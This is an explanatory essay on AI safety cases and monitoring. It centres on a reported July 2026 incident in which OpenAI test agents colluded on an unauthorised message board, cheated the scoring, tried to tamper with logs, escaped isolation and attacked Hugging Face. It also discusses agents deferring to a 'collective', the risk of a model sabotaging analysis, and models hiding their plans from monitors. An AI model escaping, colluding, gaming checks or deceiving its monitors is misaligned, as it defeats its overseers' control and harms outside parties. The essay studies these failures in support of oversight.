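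Making the monitor more sensitive produces more false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and the monitor flags 99% of violations and 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, it catches 99 of the 100 violations but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms are false. If people have to review every alarm, they may stop looking carefully, or the operator may have to let another AI system review them.

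### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A designer with a proof about one component, test results for another and a monitor for the rest needs a way to combine them. Safety-critical industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

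A safety case for a test of AI agents might claim that the test will harm nobody outside the laboratory. One premise is that the agents have at most a 1% chance of escaping their isolated environment. Another is that the monitor that detects escapes fails at most 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is at most 0.05%. But if whatever lets the agents out also lets them disable the monitor, the chance can be as high as 1%, which is twenty times greater. The conclusion can therefore be wrong even if both premises are true, because the argument also assumes that the two failures are independent.

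### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

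About 1,200 agents ran in separate environments, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. According to the summary of the findings in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some of these efforts involved trying to tamper with logs.

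Any statistical claim based on such a test would depend on the agents being isolated. If 1,200 agents work separately, Hoeffding's inequality gives their measured success rate a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But if one agent finds a trick and the others copy it, the 1,200 results may be little more informative than a single result, which has a margin of more than 100 percentage points.

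The same assumption affects estimates of risk. If each agent independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack, a group of 1,200 would contain about one attacker on average, and 700 attackers would be almost impossible. When agents can communicate, however, one agent's idea can spread to hundreds of others. An accurate estimate of how a single agent behaves alone may therefore be almost useless for predicting how the group will behave.

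The incident also casts doubt on the common assumption that agents pursue their own reward. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that accepted failure on their own task to benefit the group. One agent's recorded reasoning included the line "We should obey collective", and after some delay it apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. A proof about Nash equilibria doesn't cover agents that give up their own reward for the group, or agents that change their policies together, such as bidders who agree to keep prices low.

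According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking, to analyze the records, because reading them by hand would have taken far too long. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thought that would probably change with future models.

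Isolation had already failed elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Nobody should have treated isolation as certain after that. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape with current systems in place.

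### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The post covers technical safeguards, operational guidelines and the investigation of incidents.

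The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, partly by having people and AI agents clean up the training tasks. They should attack their own isolated environments to find gaps, store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and use a live monitor that can pause a run and call a person. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and decide how much of this recognition should block further progress. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would undermine both sampling and certification.

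Another recommendation is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave its plans out of the text instead of abandoning them, and the monitor would lose one of its best sources of evidence.

These precautions are sensible, but they don't yet make a safety case. Recording activity in a tamper-proof store, for example, removes one way for an escape to go unnoticed, but a safety case would also have to state how much risk remains, why that risk is acceptable, and what evidence would show the argument to be wrong. The thresholds for models that recognise tests come closest to this, because a measurement can stop the run. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, whereas Feakins and colleagues define a safety case by the context in which a system will be deployed.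 A system whose risk is acceptable in a sealed training environment may still pose an unacceptable risk in a marketplace full of people.

Who checks the argument also matters. After the July incident, METR asked for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, it wanted them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers. These groups may do the job well, but outsiders can't test a premise without access to the evidence behind it.

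The November post directly addresses the premise that failed in July. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it no longer relies on isolation alone. Teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents that should be out of reach. If they fail, that is good evidence that equally capable attackers would fail too, but weaker evidence about the next model, so OpenAI has to repeat the exercise as its models improve.

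Monitoring is a second line of defence. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its newer monitor, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape but more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been too late to keep the agents isolated but early enough to protect Hugging Face, if somebody had acted on the alert. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, because the developers already know what went wrong.

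### A checklist for claims of provable alignment

Seven questions help readers judge whether a claim of provable alignment means much. The table applies them to the claim that a fine of 4 for each defection makes the prisoner's dilemma provably aligned with equality, because both players will cooperate.

| Question | Answer for the fine |
|---|---|
| What does the model include? | One round between two players, with payoffs of 6, 0, 9 and 3 before fines |
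| What does the proof assume about the agents? | Each wants as much as possible for itself after fines |
| Which measurable property gives the value its meaning? | The difference between the two gains, divided by the larger one |
| Whose values count, and how did the designer combine them? | Only the designer's, since nobody asked the players |
| What kind of guarantee is it? | Both players cooperate in every equilibrium, but not necessarily on every run |
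| How much error can it tolerate? | It holds if a lone defector gains less than 10 before the fine and mutual defectors gain less than 4 each, or, with the original payoffs, if the operator catches more than 75% of defections |
| Which conditions would void it? | A player who would give up more than 1 to see the other lose, or repeated rounds between the same players, which can add other equilibria |
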